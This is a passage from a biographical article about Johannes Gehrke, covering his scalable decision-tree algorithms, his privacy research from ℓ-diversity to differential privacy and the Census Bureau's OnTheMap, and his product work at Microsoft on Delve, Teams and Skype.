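# Johannes Gehrke: database researcher, Cornell professor and Microsoft research leader

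## Who is Johannes Gehrke, and how did he become a database researcher?

Johannes Gehrke is a German computer scientist who works on database systems, data mining and data privacy. He received his PhD from the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 1999 and was a professor at Cornell University from that year until 2015. Around 2012 he went to Microsoft on a year's leave and stayed. He first built features for the company's office products and later led the architecture and machine learning behind Teams, its chat and meeting service. From 2020 to 2023 he also directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond. He is a Technical Fellow, a senior Microsoft title for engineers and scientists, and a fellow of the ACM and the IEEE, the two main professional societies in computing.

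| Years | Event |
|---|---|
| 1990–1993 | Studies computer science in Karlsruhe |
| 1993 | Moves to the University of Texas at Austin |
| 1995 | Receives a master's degree at Austin and leaves for Wisconsin |
| 1998 | Publishes RainForest and, with IBM researchers, a paper on subspace clustering |
| 1999 | Publishes BOAT, completes the PhD, joins the Cornell faculty |
| 2002 | Third edition of the textbook *Database Management Systems* |
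| 2005–2008 | Works with FAST, a Norwegian search company that Microsoft buys in 2008 |
| 2012 | Joins a Microsoft product group |
| 2015 | Leaves Cornell |
| 2020–2023 | Directs Microsoft Research in Redmond alongside a product role |

### Databases, data mining and the shortage of memory

A database system is software that stores structured data and reliably answers queries over it for many users at once. A bank, for example, uses one to keep every balance correct while thousands of tellers and machines change balances at the same time and a manager looks up yesterday's deposits by branch. The person writing such a query knows what they want to find out. Data mining starts from a less specific request, either to find patterns in a large collection of data or to build a model from it that predicts something, such as which new customers are likely to buy.

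Where data is stored matters a great deal in both fields. A processor works on data in main memory, which is fast but was small in the 1990s. The rest stayed on disk and had to be read in piece by piece, so researchers measured the work a method required in scans, or complete passes over the data. In *SLIQ*, Mehta, Agrawal and Rissanen (1996) described training sets of several million examples as common in data mining. Five million records of ten four-byte numbers take up 200 megabytes, while a home computer of 1998 had 64 megabytes of main memory.

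Most methods from statistics and machine learning didn't address the problem, because their inventors tested them on small data. In *RainForest* (1998), Gehrke, Ramakrishnan and Ganti pointed out that the largest training set in Statlog, a popular benchmark collection, had 57,000 records. One workaround was to split a big dataset into pieces that fitted in memory and learn from each piece separately, but the resulting models were worse than one trained on all the data at once.

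### From Karlsruhe to Wisconsin by way of theory

In a 2019 Microsoft Research podcast, Gehrke recalled that he chose Austin in 1993 to work with Avi Silberschatz, a database researcher. Silberschatz left for Bell Labs that year, and Austin had nobody else in the field, so Gehrke spent two years with Greg Plaxton, a theorist who worked on algorithms. Gehrke said he learned a great deal from Plaxton, including that "I'm not a really great algorithms researcher".

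He then moved to Wisconsin and switched to databases, working under Raghu Ramakrishnan. Ramakrishnan's adviser had been Silberschatz, whom Gehrke had crossed the Atlantic to work with. According to a Packard Foundation profile, Ramakrishnan's work influenced how commercial database systems plan their queries. Ramakrishnan later became chief scientist at Yahoo and then, like Gehrke, a Technical Fellow at Microsoft.

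Gehrke told the interviewer that his years in Austin taught him the value of writing things down precisely and thinking about problems formally. When he meets a good question, he tries not to jump to the first answer. He checks whether somebody has already solved it, perhaps in theory, and how it relates to formal problems others have studied.

### How RainForest grows a decision tree

Gehrke's 1999 dissertation was titled "Scalable Classification Tree Construction", according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project. A classification tree is a decision tree that predicts a record's class through a series of questions about its attributes. Gehrke developed RainForest with Ramakrishnan and Venkatesh Ganti, a fellow Wisconsin researcher, to grow such trees from data that does not fit in memory.

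In their conference tutorial *Advances in Decision Tree Construction*, Gehrke and Loh (2001) illustrated the idea with ten customers' ages, the type of car each drives (minivan, sports car or truck) and whether each bought a product.

| Customer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 20 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 25 | 40 | 20 |
| Car | M | M | T | S | S | T | M | M | M | S |
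| Bought | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

Growing a tree means choosing a question that divides the customers into groups as uniform as possible, then repeating this within each group. A common measure of uniformity, the Gini index, equals one minus the sum of the squared shares of the classes. It is zero when everyone in a group belongs to the same class. Seven of the ten customers bought, so the whole table scores 1 − 0.7² − 0.3² = 0.42. The score of a split is the average of its two groups' scores, weighted by their sizes, and the best split is the one with the lowest score.

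Gehrke and Loh gave an example in which counting wrong predictions fails to measure a split's progress. Eight of ten records belong to one class, and the split produces one group with five records of that class and one of the other, and a second group with three and one. Predicting the majority class gives two errors both before and after the split. The Gini index falls slightly, from 0.32 to about 0.317, so it reflects the improvement.

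To score every possible split of the ten customers, the algorithm needs only these counts:

| Attribute | Value | Bought | Did not buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Age | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Age | 30 | 3 | 0 |
| Age | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| Car | Sports | 2 | 1 |
| Car | Truck | 0 | 2 |
| Car | Minivan | 5 | 0 |

Take the question "25 or younger?". Adding the first two rows gives two buyers and three non-buyers on one side, which score 0.48. On the other side are five buyers and nobody else, which score zero. The weighted average is 0.24. The other candidates come out the same way:

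| Split | One side (bought / not) | Other side (bought / not) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 20 or not | 1 / 2 | 6 / 1 | 0.305 |
| Age up to 25 or above | 2 / 3 | 5 / 0 | 0.240 |
| Age up to 30 or above | 5 / 3 | 2 / 0 | 0.375 |
| Sports car or not | 2 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 0.419 |
| Minivan or not | 5 / 0 | 2 / 3 | 0.240 |
| Truck or not | 0 / 2 | 7 / 1 | 0.175 |

"Truck or not" wins. (It is the best single step and not necessarily the start of the smallest tree. Gehrke and Loh drew one for the same customers that starts with age and needs two questions in all, whereas a tree that starts with trucks needs three.)

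The calculation never used the link between a customer's age and their car. Each attribute needs only its own table, which counts records by value and class. Gehrke and colleagues named this table an AVC-set, for "attribute-value, class label". Its size depends on how many different values the attribute takes, not on the number of records. With ten million customers of the same four ages and three car types, the tables would still hold fourteen counts.

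The tables cannot replace the data, however, because once the truck drivers are in their own branch, the algorithm needs the ages of the remaining eight customers. The first set of counts does not contain them, so it has to read the disk again. RF-Write, the simplest of the four versions in the paper, reads the data once to build the counts and a second time to write each record into a file for its branch, then repeats the process on each file. RF-Read writes no files and rereads the original data every time, which becomes slow once a level of the tree has too many branches for their counts to fit in memory together. RF-Hybrid begins like RF-Read and switches to writing files at that point. RF-Vertical handles data for which the first set of counts is too big to fit in memory as a whole, although each attribute's table fits by itself.

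One step in RF-Hybrid also fits the habit Gehrke says he picked up in Austin. While RF-Hybrid writes the files, it uses spare memory to build counts for some of the new branches, and each branch it includes saves one later pass over that branch's records. Gehrke and colleagues recognised that choosing which branches to include is the knapsack problem, a classic theory problem about packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. No fast exact method is known, so they used a quick approximation that always achieves at least half the best possible saving.

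They compared RainForest with Sprint, then the fastest scalable method. Sprint keeps a separate sorted list for every attribute, which can triple the size of the database, and at each split it must match record numbers to divide all the lists consistently. RainForest was about five times as fast on a task that produces small trees and about eight times as fast on one that produces large trees. The team wrote its own version of Sprint and improved it in two places, which makes the comparison fairer than many. The data was synthetic, with nine attributes, because no public dataset was big enough. RainForest's counts for the first split needed at most about 17 megabytes of memory, but an attribute with a different value for nearly every record would need far more. Sprint has no such minimum memory requirement.

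Gehrke and colleagues wrote that speed was not their main aim. They examined the tree-growing methods in the literature and found that, as far as they knew, all of them could choose splits from such counts. RainForest could therefore run any of them on large data and produce exactly the tree that the original would have produced with unlimited memory. It also reproduces their faults, such as the Gini index's bias towards attributes with many values. Gehrke and Loh showed that the expected improvement from an attribute with no bearing on the outcome is 2p(1−p)(n−1)/N, where p is the share of one class, n the number of categories and N the number of records. On average, a useless attribute with ten categories therefore looks nine times as good as a useless one with two. They proposed choosing attributes by how likely it was that their improvement would arise by chance.

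### BOAT and subspace clustering

RainForest still needed at least one scan of the data for every level of the tree. *BOAT* (Gehrke, Ganti and colleagues, 1999) built several levels in two scans. It grows a provisional tree from a small sample, then refines it against the full data and rebuilds any part that is wrong. The final tree is again identical to the one a conventional method would give, and Gehrke and his colleagues reported an average performance gain of 300% over earlier work. BOAT could also update a tree when records were added or removed, without rebuilding it from scratch. Research on the problem continues. *Nearly Optimal Bounds for Computing Decision Tree Splits in Data Streams* (Ta and Vu, 2026) finds a nearly best Gini split in a single pass, using memory that depends mainly on how much error one accepts, but it does not guarantee exact results as RainForest and BOAT did.

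The third paper of these years, *Automatic Subspace Clustering of High Dimensional Data for Data Mining Applications* (Agrawal, Gehrke and colleagues, 1998), came from IBM's Almaden research centre in California. It presents a way to find clusters, or regions where records crowd together, in data with dozens of attributes. Such data is so thinly spread that clusters may show up only when one looks at a few attributes at a time. In the paper's example, people plotted by age and salary form no cluster, but plotting them by salary alone shows two. The algorithm, CLIQUE, divides each attribute into intervals and looks for crowded regions in single attributes first, then in larger and larger combinations. It can skip most combinations because a region crowded in three attributes must also be crowded in any two of them.

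Database researchers have cited Gehrke's subspace clustering work more than his thesis work. On the Database Paper Browser's *Johannes Gehrke* page, which ranks papers from database conferences by citations, subspace clustering ranks second among his papers, RainForest twelfth and BOAT twenty-second.

### The cow book

Ramakrishnan had written the first edition of the textbook *Database Management Systems* before Gehrke joined him. Gehrke told Microsoft Research that he was interested in writing and that the two often talked about the book, until Ramakrishnan invited him to work on the second edition. They also wrote the third edition together, published in 2002, which added material on Internet applications. Database teachers know the textbook as the "cow book". It explains what it takes to build relational database systems such as Oracle or Microsoft's SQL Server, which keep data in tables.

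By 2019 Gehrke considered his book with Ramakrishnan "somewhat outdated", citing mainly the cloud. Companies had at first moved their old database systems to rented data centres unchanged, but engineers then began to design new ones that ran on top of other cloud services. Systems spread over many machines and places, a niche subject in 2002, had become central. Data had grown from terabytes to exabytes, a factor of a million. Gehrke said that he and Ramakrishnan discussed a new edition every year, but that it was no longer clear what a database system was, and still early to say which principles of the new systems would last.

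Two years later he sat on a panel subtitled "Is the 'cow book' dead?" at VLDB, one of the field's main conferences. In the announcement, *The future of data(base) education*, Ives, Pottinger and colleagues (2021) worried that many prospective students saw databases as an increasingly niche area next to machine learning and data science. The panel was to debate whom the traditional course was for and which topics it should drop. In their written account, *VLDB Panel Summary*, the same five people (Ives, Gehrke and colleagues, 2021) reported, however, that enrolment in traditional database courses was at an all-time high. The difficulty, they wrote, was that new data science courses covered much of the same ground for students with less background in computing.

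The 2002 edition is the latest that certainly exists, though booksellers list a newer one. One German bookseller's entry for *Database Management Systems* (2026) gives a fourth edition with a publication date of 18 March 2026, and another's, for Gehrke and Ramakrishnan (2026), *Database Management Systems*, gives 7 April. Both German entries reuse the third edition's blurb to describe the contents. A London shop's page for Gehrke's *Database Management Systems* offers the book for pre-order, also dated 7 April. These dates may only come from a publisher's schedule.

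## What did he and his students contribute at Cornell, and what was it honoured for?

Gehrke started at Cornell in August 1999 as an assistant professor and rose to Tisch University Professor, an endowed chair. He led the Big Red Data Group, which worked on large datasets. He graduated 25 PhD students, according to ACM SIGKDD's *SIGKDD Honors Career Achievements in Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining* (2021). He was programme co-chair of KDD, the main data mining conference, in 2004 and programme chair of VLDB in 2007.

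Gehrke's doctoral algorithms had made it practical to mine very large datasets. Many of the most useful datasets describe people, but the owners of such data had no reliable way to share it. In a statement for the Blavatnik Awards, prizes for young scientists, he said there had historically been "little formal foundation of what it means to protect privacy". He said that overly strict controls get in researchers' way, while lax ones help attackers match data to individuals.

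### What a scrambled record gives away

One way to mine personal data is to have each customer's computer scramble their record before sending it. The company can correct for the scrambling in its totals without knowing anyone's true record. In *Limiting privacy breaches in privacy preserving data mining* (2003), Evfimievski, Gehrke and Srikant showed that such a scheme can protect people on average and still expose some of them.

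In a 2004 talk, *Statistical Privacy For Privacy Preserving Information Sharing*, Gehrke gave an example of how scrambled data can still reveal what a customer listed. Ten million customers each list ten items from a catalogue of 10,000. Software keeps each item with a probability of 20% and otherwise replaces it with a random one. Suppose 1% of customers listed three items, a, b and c, and 5% listed exactly two of them. After scrambling, about 800 of the customers who listed all three still show all three. Only about 15 other records show the same combination, because random replacement rarely produces it. A company that sees a, b and c together in a scrambled record can therefore be about 98% sure that the customer really listed them, compared with 1% before seeing the record.

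Evfimievski and his co-authors prevented such jumps with a condition on the scrambling itself. For any scrambled record, they compared how likely each possible true record was to produce it. If no true record is more than γ times as likely as another, seeing the scrambled version can multiply the odds of any guess by at most γ. A belief of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and a belief of 50% means even odds, so a γ below 19 rules out a jump from 5% to 50%. In general, a jump from α to β cannot happen if

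γ < (β/α) × (1−α)/(1−β).

One can check this without knowing how the data is distributed. In the catalogue example, a listed item is about 2,500 times as likely to be kept as to be replaced by any particular other item, which is why three matches reveal so much.

### Four patients with the same diagnosis

Hospitals and statistical agencies often want to publish whole tables, but removing the names is not enough to protect people's privacy. *ℓ-Diversity* (2006), by Machanavajjhala, Gehrke and colleagues, cited an estimate that gender, date of birth and five-digit zip code together identify 87% of the US population. The privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney had used these attributes to link Massachusetts voter rolls to supposedly anonymous medical data and find the governor's records.

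Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati proposed k-anonymity as a defence. The publisher blurs the identifying attributes until each record shares them with at least k−1 others. Gehrke worked on the weaknesses of this rule with his doctoral students Ashwin Machanavajjhala and Daniel Kifer, and with Muthuramakrishnan Venkitasubramaniam, also at Cornell. Their example was a fictitious hospital, and these are four of its twelve patients:

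| True zip code | True age | True nationality | Published zip code | Published age | Published nationality | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13053 | 31 | American | 130xx | 30–39 | hidden | Cancer |
| 13053 | 37 | Indian | 130xx | 30–39 | hidden | Cancer |
| 13068 | 36 | Japanese | 130xx | 30–39 | hidden | Cancer |
| 13068 | 35 | American | 130xx | 30–39 | hidden | Cancer |

The published columns satisfy k-anonymity with k = 4. Suppose Alice saw an ambulance collect her neighbour Bob, a 31-year-old American in zip code 13053. She can't tell which of the four records is Bob's, but all four patients have cancer, so she knows that Bob does too. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a later PhD thesis, compares this with public voter rolls, where anyone can "identify" a person because the names are printed, but doing so reveals nothing sensitive. The harm in the hospital case comes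 from learning the diagnosis.

Such groups need not be rare. Machanavajjhala and his co-authors considered 60,000 records in groups of five, with three possible diagnoses unrelated to the other attributes. About one group in 81 would have a single diagnosis by chance, exposing some 740 people. The researchers also tested a US census dataset with salary class as the sensitive attribute, and eight of its nine least-blurred 6-anonymous versions contained such groups.

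Outside knowledge can also help an attacker. In another group of four at the same hospital, two patients have heart disease and two have a viral infection. Alice knows that her Japanese pen friend Umeko is in that group and that heart disease is very uncommon among Japanese people, so she concludes that Umeko has the infection.

The remedy, ℓ-diversity, requires every group to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute. An attacker then needs ℓ−1 damaging pieces of outside knowledge to rule out all but one of them. One exact version uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the values are spread. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of each diagnosis in a group, the rule is

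−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ≥ log ℓ.

Three equally common diagnoses give ℓ = 3. When the researchers regrouped the hospital's patients, Bob's group had one heart patient, one patient with a viral infection and two with cancer, which gives ℓ = 2.8. The entropy rule can be impossible to meet when one value dominates the whole table, for example if 90% of a clinic's patients have heart problems. The researchers therefore also offered a looser rule, which limits how far the most common value may outnumber the rarer ones.

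Existing k-anonymity programs could produce ℓ-diverse tables with only a different test. In the journal version, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues acknowledged that Øhrn and Ohno-Machado had already discussed the single-diagnosis problem in 1999 and offered a solution that was the same as the entropy rule.

### From ℓ-diversity to differential privacy

An ℓ-diverse table can still reveal a lot about someone. Half the patients in Bob's new group have cancer, so Alice would now think he has a 50% chance of having it, which may be far higher than she believed before. The original paper showed that a table with two sensitive attributes can be diverse in each and still reveal someone's sensitive information once an attacker rules out a single value. A more general problem is that tables from different publishers can together reveal something that neither publisher could detect by checking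 its own table. Suppose Bob has visited two hospitals, and both publish 3-diverse tables. If his group in one table contains cancer, flu and asthma, and his group in the other contains cancer, diabetes and ulcers, anyone who knows about both visits can conclude that he has cancer.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in the same year as ℓ-diversity, puts the condition on the procedure that produces the results. Drechsler (2021), in *Differential Privacy for Government Agencies*, gave the standard definition. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs. The procedure M is ε-differentially private if

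P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

With ε = 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of any result by only about 10%. Procedures usually achieve this by adding random noise, so a hospital might report 203 cancer patients when it has 201. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows. Privacy losses from separate releases add up, so two releases at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of at most 0.2. A smaller ε requires more noise, which makes the results less accurate.

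This looks a lot like the condition Evfimievski, Gehrke and Srikant had published three years earlier, because both limit a ratio of probabilities. With γ = e^ε, their condition is what researchers now call local differential privacy, in which people scramble their own data before anyone collects it.

### OnTheMap and the claim to be first

OnTheMap is a US Census Bureau website that shows where people live and work, down to the census block. There are about eight million blocks, so a true count of commuters between two of them could easily point to one person's home. The Bureau publishes synthetic data instead. An algorithm estimates where each group of workers lives and then draws made-up workers from that estimate. Machanavajjhala, Kifer, John Abowd, Gehrke and Lars Vilhuber analysed how much such data can reveal in *Privacy* (2008).

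*Formal Privacy Guarantees and Analytical Validity of OnTheMap Public-Use Data* (2008), a workshop presentation by the economist Fredrik Andersson, includes an example in which ten people share a workplace. An attacker knows that nine of them live in area A, but not whether the tenth lives in B or C. Before drawing synthetic workers, the algorithm adds a tenth of an imaginary worker to each area. B therefore has a weight of 1.1 if the tenth person lives there and 0.1 otherwise. This makes a synthetic worker eleven times as likely to land in B if the tenth person lives there, which corresponds to an ε of 2.4 (the natural logarithm of 11) for one draw. Without the imaginary share, a synthetic worker could appear in B only if a real one lived there, so a single appearance would reveal where the tenth person lives, and ε would be infinite.

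Every area therefore needs some imaginary workers, but spreading them across eight million blocks would fill the map with people who live absurdly far from their jobs. The Bureau merged distant blocks into larger areas and used published commuting data to place the imaginary workers sensibly. It also dropped most of the very long commutes missing from that data. Gehrke and his co-authors had found that strict definitions of privacy, which guard against very unlikely breaches, were too conservative for this map. OnTheMap therefore uses a weaker form that allows a small probability, δ, of exceeding the limit.

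The version released in 2008 had an ε of 8.99 and a δ of one in a million. This is a loose guarantee, since it allows one person's record to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 8,000. In the worst case, that could raise an attacker's suspicion about the person from a probability of one in a thousand to 89%, but this assumes the attacker already knows all the data except that person's record.

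The Blavatnik Awards' profile of Gehrke describes OnTheMap as the "first time any official statistical agency worldwide released such data". Abowd (2021), in *Declaration of John M. Abowd*, told a US court that it was the world's first production use of differential privacy. Abowd, Benedetto and colleagues (2020), in *The modernization of statistical disclosure limitation at the U.S. Census Bureau*, made the same claim with two qualifications. The guarantee covered only where workers live, while an older noise method with no such guarantee protected the workplace figures. Statistical agencies had also already used randomised response, a 1960s survey technique in which chance partly determines each answer. This technique satisfies differential privacy, although nobody could have known that at the time.

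These sources are not independent, since everyone who wrote the 2008 paper except Gehrke also co-wrote the 2020 account. Drechsler, who worked on neither, called OnTheMap the only large-scale use of differential privacy by a government agency for many years. The evidence supports the narrower claim that OnTheMap, from its third version, was the first official product built to meet a formal privacy guarantee, which covered only home locations. According to Andersson, the Bureau released that version in September 2008. The first official version, from 2006, already used synthetic data but had no formal guarantee.

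The Bureau later adopted differential privacy for the 2020 Census, a far larger project. It kept the state population totals exact and added noise to more detailed figures. Researchers who examined test runs worried about accuracy. Drechsler pointed out that the final settings favoured accuracy much more than those in the tests, and that users had largely ignored the errors in earlier censuses.

### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

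Gehrke also worked on prediction models that people can read. Decision trees are readable while they are small, but the most accurate methods, such as neural networks or combinations of hundreds of trees, are not. From 2012 he worked on an alternative with Yin Lou, a Cornell doctoral student, and Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research. It builds on additive models, an older statistical method:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

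Each x is one input, such as a patient's age, and each f is a curve that shows how much that input raises or lowers the prediction. β₀ is a constant. E[y] is the expected outcome, here the probability of death, and g converts it to a scale on which the effects add up. A doctor can look at the age curve and see exactly what age contributes.

A sum of separate curves can't capture how inputs combine, for example if age matters more in patients with cancer. In 2013 Lou, Caruana, Gehrke and the statistician Giles Hooker added terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for selected pairs of inputs. The method first fits the single curves, then keeps the pairs that best explain the remaining errors. People can read each pair's term as a heat map.

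In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues applied the method to a problem from the 1990s. Researchers had wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models in that project, but a simpler system trained on the same kind of data had produced a rule that patients with asthma were at lower risk of dying.

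The pattern in the data was real. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that kept them alive. The researchers could have corrected the neural network for asthma, but they rejected it because they had no way to find out what similar patterns it had learned.

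The additive model also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but anyone could see this in its asthma graph. An expert could delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The data covered 14,199 patients with 46 attributes each, and the model used only 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of attributes.

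The team measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than for one who did not. They also tested the models on a larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Hospital readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
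| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Random forests and LogitBoost each combine many trees, so these results suggest that a model can be readable without losing much accuracy. However, the differences are small, and AUC cannot detect the asthma problem because the patients in the test data had received the same special care. Caruana (2022) noted in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unedited model is good for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen under current treatment, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. An expert can find such errors in readable curves, but only by recognising them as errors.

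Microsoft now distributes a version of the method, the Explainable Boosting Machine, in its free InterpretML software. Analysts use it to make predictions from tables of data when they need to inspect or edit the model.

### Queries over sensors and streams

Gehrke also extended database queries to data that had not yet reached a database. In a statement of his research interests, he predicted that large networks of small sensors would turn the physical world into "a computing platform" and that a "data tsunami" would follow. To find the average temperature in a building with a thousand battery-powered sensors, every sensor could send its reading to a central computer, but the radio traffic would drain the batteries. Instead, each sensor can add its reading to a running sum and count received from its neighbours, then pass the totals on. Gehrke and Yong Yao took this approach in a Cornell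 system called Cougar. Data streams, such as stock prices or network traffic, raise a related problem. Unlike RainForest, which could reread its data from disk, a system that processes a stream may see the data only once, and it must keep its answers up to date without storing everything.

### Honours

In 2002 Gehrke received a Career award from the US National Science Foundation, which supports promising new faculty. According to the Cornell Daily Sun's *Faculty Members Receive NSF Awards*, the grants were worth about $350,000 over five years, and his was for work on data mining. The IEEE Computer Society also lists a Sloan Fellowship, which he had received by 2011, and Cornell prizes for teaching and scholarship. Germany's Humboldt Foundation gave him its research award in 2010.

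In 2011 he won the IEEE Computer Society's Technical Achievement Award and a regional Blavatnik award for faculty, the latter for developing "the science of managing and mining large data sets". He became an ACM Fellow in 2014 and an IEEE Fellow in 2020.

Gehrke received the 2021 SIGKDD Innovation Award, the highest technical honour in data mining, "for his outstanding contributions to new data mining algorithms and data privacy", according to ACM SIGKDD's award document. ACM SIGKDD's press release (2021) instead lists database systems, distributed systems and machine learning. These are the research interests in the biography below the official citation, and the release's writer may have copied them from there, so the citation is the better guide to what the committee honoured. Rakesh Agrawal, Gehrke's co-author on subspace clustering, was one of the committee's eight members, and Gehrke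 himself sat on SIGKDD's executive committee at the time.

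## Why did he leave Cornell for Microsoft, and what did he build there?

Gehrke came to Microsoft through search, a subject he says he knew nothing about when he started. Bjorn Olstad, chief technology officer of FAST Search & Transfer, a Norwegian company that made search software for businesses, visited Cornell to give a talk. Two of Gehrke's Cornell colleagues already worked with FAST. Gehrke told Microsoft Research that he and Olstad had planned to meet for half an hour but talked for two or three hours. He found that search involved database and distributed systems problems he had ideas about, and he joined FAST as an adviser in 2005.

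He spent a sabbatical in 2007 and 2008 working for FAST from Germany. In January 2008 Microsoft offered about $1.2 billion for FAST, 42% above its latest share price (Microsoft, 2008). It completed the purchase on 25 April and kept a search development centre in Oslo (Microsoft, 2008). Microsoft's biography of Gehrke lists him as FAST's chief scientist from 2005 to 2008. An older biography from UTRC, a transport research centre, gives 2007 to 2008, which fits better with his own account that he advised FAST first.

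The purchase briefly made Gehrke a Microsoft employee, but he went back to Cornell because he couldn't yet imagine leaving academia. Around 2012 he and people from FAST had an idea for a product that would use the traces of everyday office work to find what each person needed. He negotiated a year's leave to build it at Microsoft, saying "Microsoft is the place to build it because it has all the data". He said he stayed because there was so much more to learn there.

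Microsoft's biography dates his product roles from 2013, not 2012, possibly because it omits part of his leave from Cornell. His two careers overlapped for a while, and the Blavatnik Awards' profile lists him as both a Cornell professor and a Microsoft Distinguished Engineer, a senior rank. His Cornell post ended in 2015, and by July 2019 he was a Technical Fellow at Microsoft.

### The Office Graph and Delve

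FAST had sold its software to companies such as Best Buy and the Financial Times. Consultants then customised it for each customer, and Gehrke said it looked like a black box after that. FAST had little chance to learn from how people used it.

Search inside a company needs that kind of evidence more than web search does. A web search engine can judge a page by the links to it and by what millions of people click. A company has far fewer people, who search less often, and its documents contain few links. The files are also scattered across personal folders and team sites, with little to show which ones matter.

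Once companies moved their work to Office 365, the subscription version of Office, Microsoft's servers recorded much of the information FAST had lacked. For example, if one person shares a file with another, the two are probably working together. The Office Graph stores such links among people, documents and activities. It draws on records of who edits, views or shares a file, who meets, emails or chats with whom, and whom people follow on Yammer, Microsoft's social network for companies.

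Delve was the first app to use these links. Ashok Kuppusamy (2014), a manager in the FAST team in Norway, described looking for a colleague's slides on speed skating, which he had seen in a meeting. He had no link to the file and did not know where it was. The Office Graph recorded which meetings he had attended, who had presented in them and where each presentation was stored, so Delve could follow those links and list the file under "Presented to me".

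Delve also ranked a user's closest colleagues. It combined signals from email, chat and shared document editing, since email alone is a poor guide to who works together. It then filled a personal feed with documents that the user and the people around them were working on. Someone looking for Dan's document about learning could type "Dan" and browse what Dan had been working on, instead of searching for "learning" and getting every file that contained the word. Delve showed only documents the user already had permission to open, and it kept private which documents a person had viewed.

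User behaviour provided a check on the ranking. Gehrke gave the example of someone who always clicks on the fifteenth person in the list and never on the first fourteen, which suggests that the order is wrong.

Microsoft's biography of Gehrke says he "designed and built" the Office Graph and Delve, but he described the work as a joint effort with people from FAST. MIT Technology Review's *Microsoft Readies a Virtual Assistant for the Corporate World* (2014) also credits former FAST employees. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft details social Office Graph updates coming to Office 365 in 2014* (2014), the Office Graph built on an earlier graph from Yammer.

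Delve, the product Gehrke had come to Microsoft to build, was not a great success. Kuppusamy wrote that Microsoft teams using it held fewer meetings and sent fewer status reports, but gave no figures. Office 365 for IT Pros' *The Demise of Office Delve* (2023) judged that the app "never achieved much traction". Microsoft retired it in December 2024 but kept the underlying services and data, according to its *Guidance for retiring Delve in your organization*. The Office Graph, by then the Microsoft Graph, remained in use.

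### Why some customers wanted Delve switched off

Julia White, then general manager of Office, promoted Delve to MIT Technology Review by saying, "It knows everything I'm doing". Some customers disliked that about the app and told Microsoft to turn it off.

Gehrke pointed out that Delve used only information customers already had, such as a document's version history or a person's own email. He concluded that what software "cooks" out of such data "may still be more disturbing than the individual pieces". His academic work on privacy had dealt with a similar problem, in which two published tables that each look safe reveal a diagnosis when combined. Access controls do not solve this problem, because they check whether someone may open each file, not what the files reveal together.

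Gehrke also noted that in the United States an employer usually owns all the data its employees produce at work. He said Microsoft wanted to use this data to make people more productive, not to tell a manager that someone had arrived at nine and left at four. This was a statement of intent, and it relied on his belief that employees and employers want the same thing.

Gehrke said he had never seen any customer data at Microsoft and could not log in to the machines that held it. His team therefore had to improve its models by looking at how well a ranking performed, without seeing the messages or documents behind it.

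He also distinguished Microsoft's aims from those of consumer apps that try to hold people's attention. He said customers "hire" Microsoft to get a job done, so it should measure success by whether they finish the document or proposal. More minutes in the app are not the goal, he said, "because that's not what you pay us for".

### Teams and Software 2.0

Gehrke next worked on Teams, which combines chat, video meetings and shared document editing, and connects to other companies' tools. He credited a competitor, Slack, with pioneering the general model. He became chief architect and head of machine learning for IC3, the Intelligent Communications and Conversations Cloud, which powers Teams. One of his first jobs was to help replace its ageing chat service with a new design.

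Gehrke said his main worry was that engineers had to keep changing a service that people used around the clock, with little room for mistakes. Everyone on the leadership team took a turn as incident manager about every eight to ten weeks, and on his turns he got up in the middle of the night if something broke. He thought people who had never done this did not really know what running such a service meant.

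He moved on from architecture to what he called Software 2.0. In ordinary software, experts turn their knowledge into code, as when an audio engineer writes rules for recognising background noise. In Software 2.0, engineers collect examples and train a model on them to replace the rules. Gehrke's team was replacing one part of Teams after another with deep neural networks, and in July 2019 he hoped to ship the first results that year.

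Deep networks lacked the good engineering tools that had been developed for code over decades. Programmers can split a program into modules, test each one and trace an error to a particular line. "Good luck with debugging the deep net!" he said. At Cornell he had worked on prediction models whose mistakes an expert could spot in a curve, but a deep network has no such curves. He put the state of the art in 2019 at about "1.5 or 1.6".

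### How Resonance replaced fixed settings in Skype

Microsoft used a small version of the same idea in Skype, its older calling app. Large programs contain hundreds of fixed numbers, such as time limits and buffer sizes, which engineers choose by intuition or testing. In *Resonance* (2020), Gupchup, Aazami and colleagues replaced three of these numbers with small models. Gehrke was the last of the paper's 26 authors.

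One of the numbers determined how long Skype waited after a caller's connection went silent before switching to another network, for example from Wi-Fi to 4G. Switching too early interrupts a call that might have recovered, but if Skype waits too long, the caller hangs up. People on phones hang up sooner than people at desks, so no single waiting time suits everyone.

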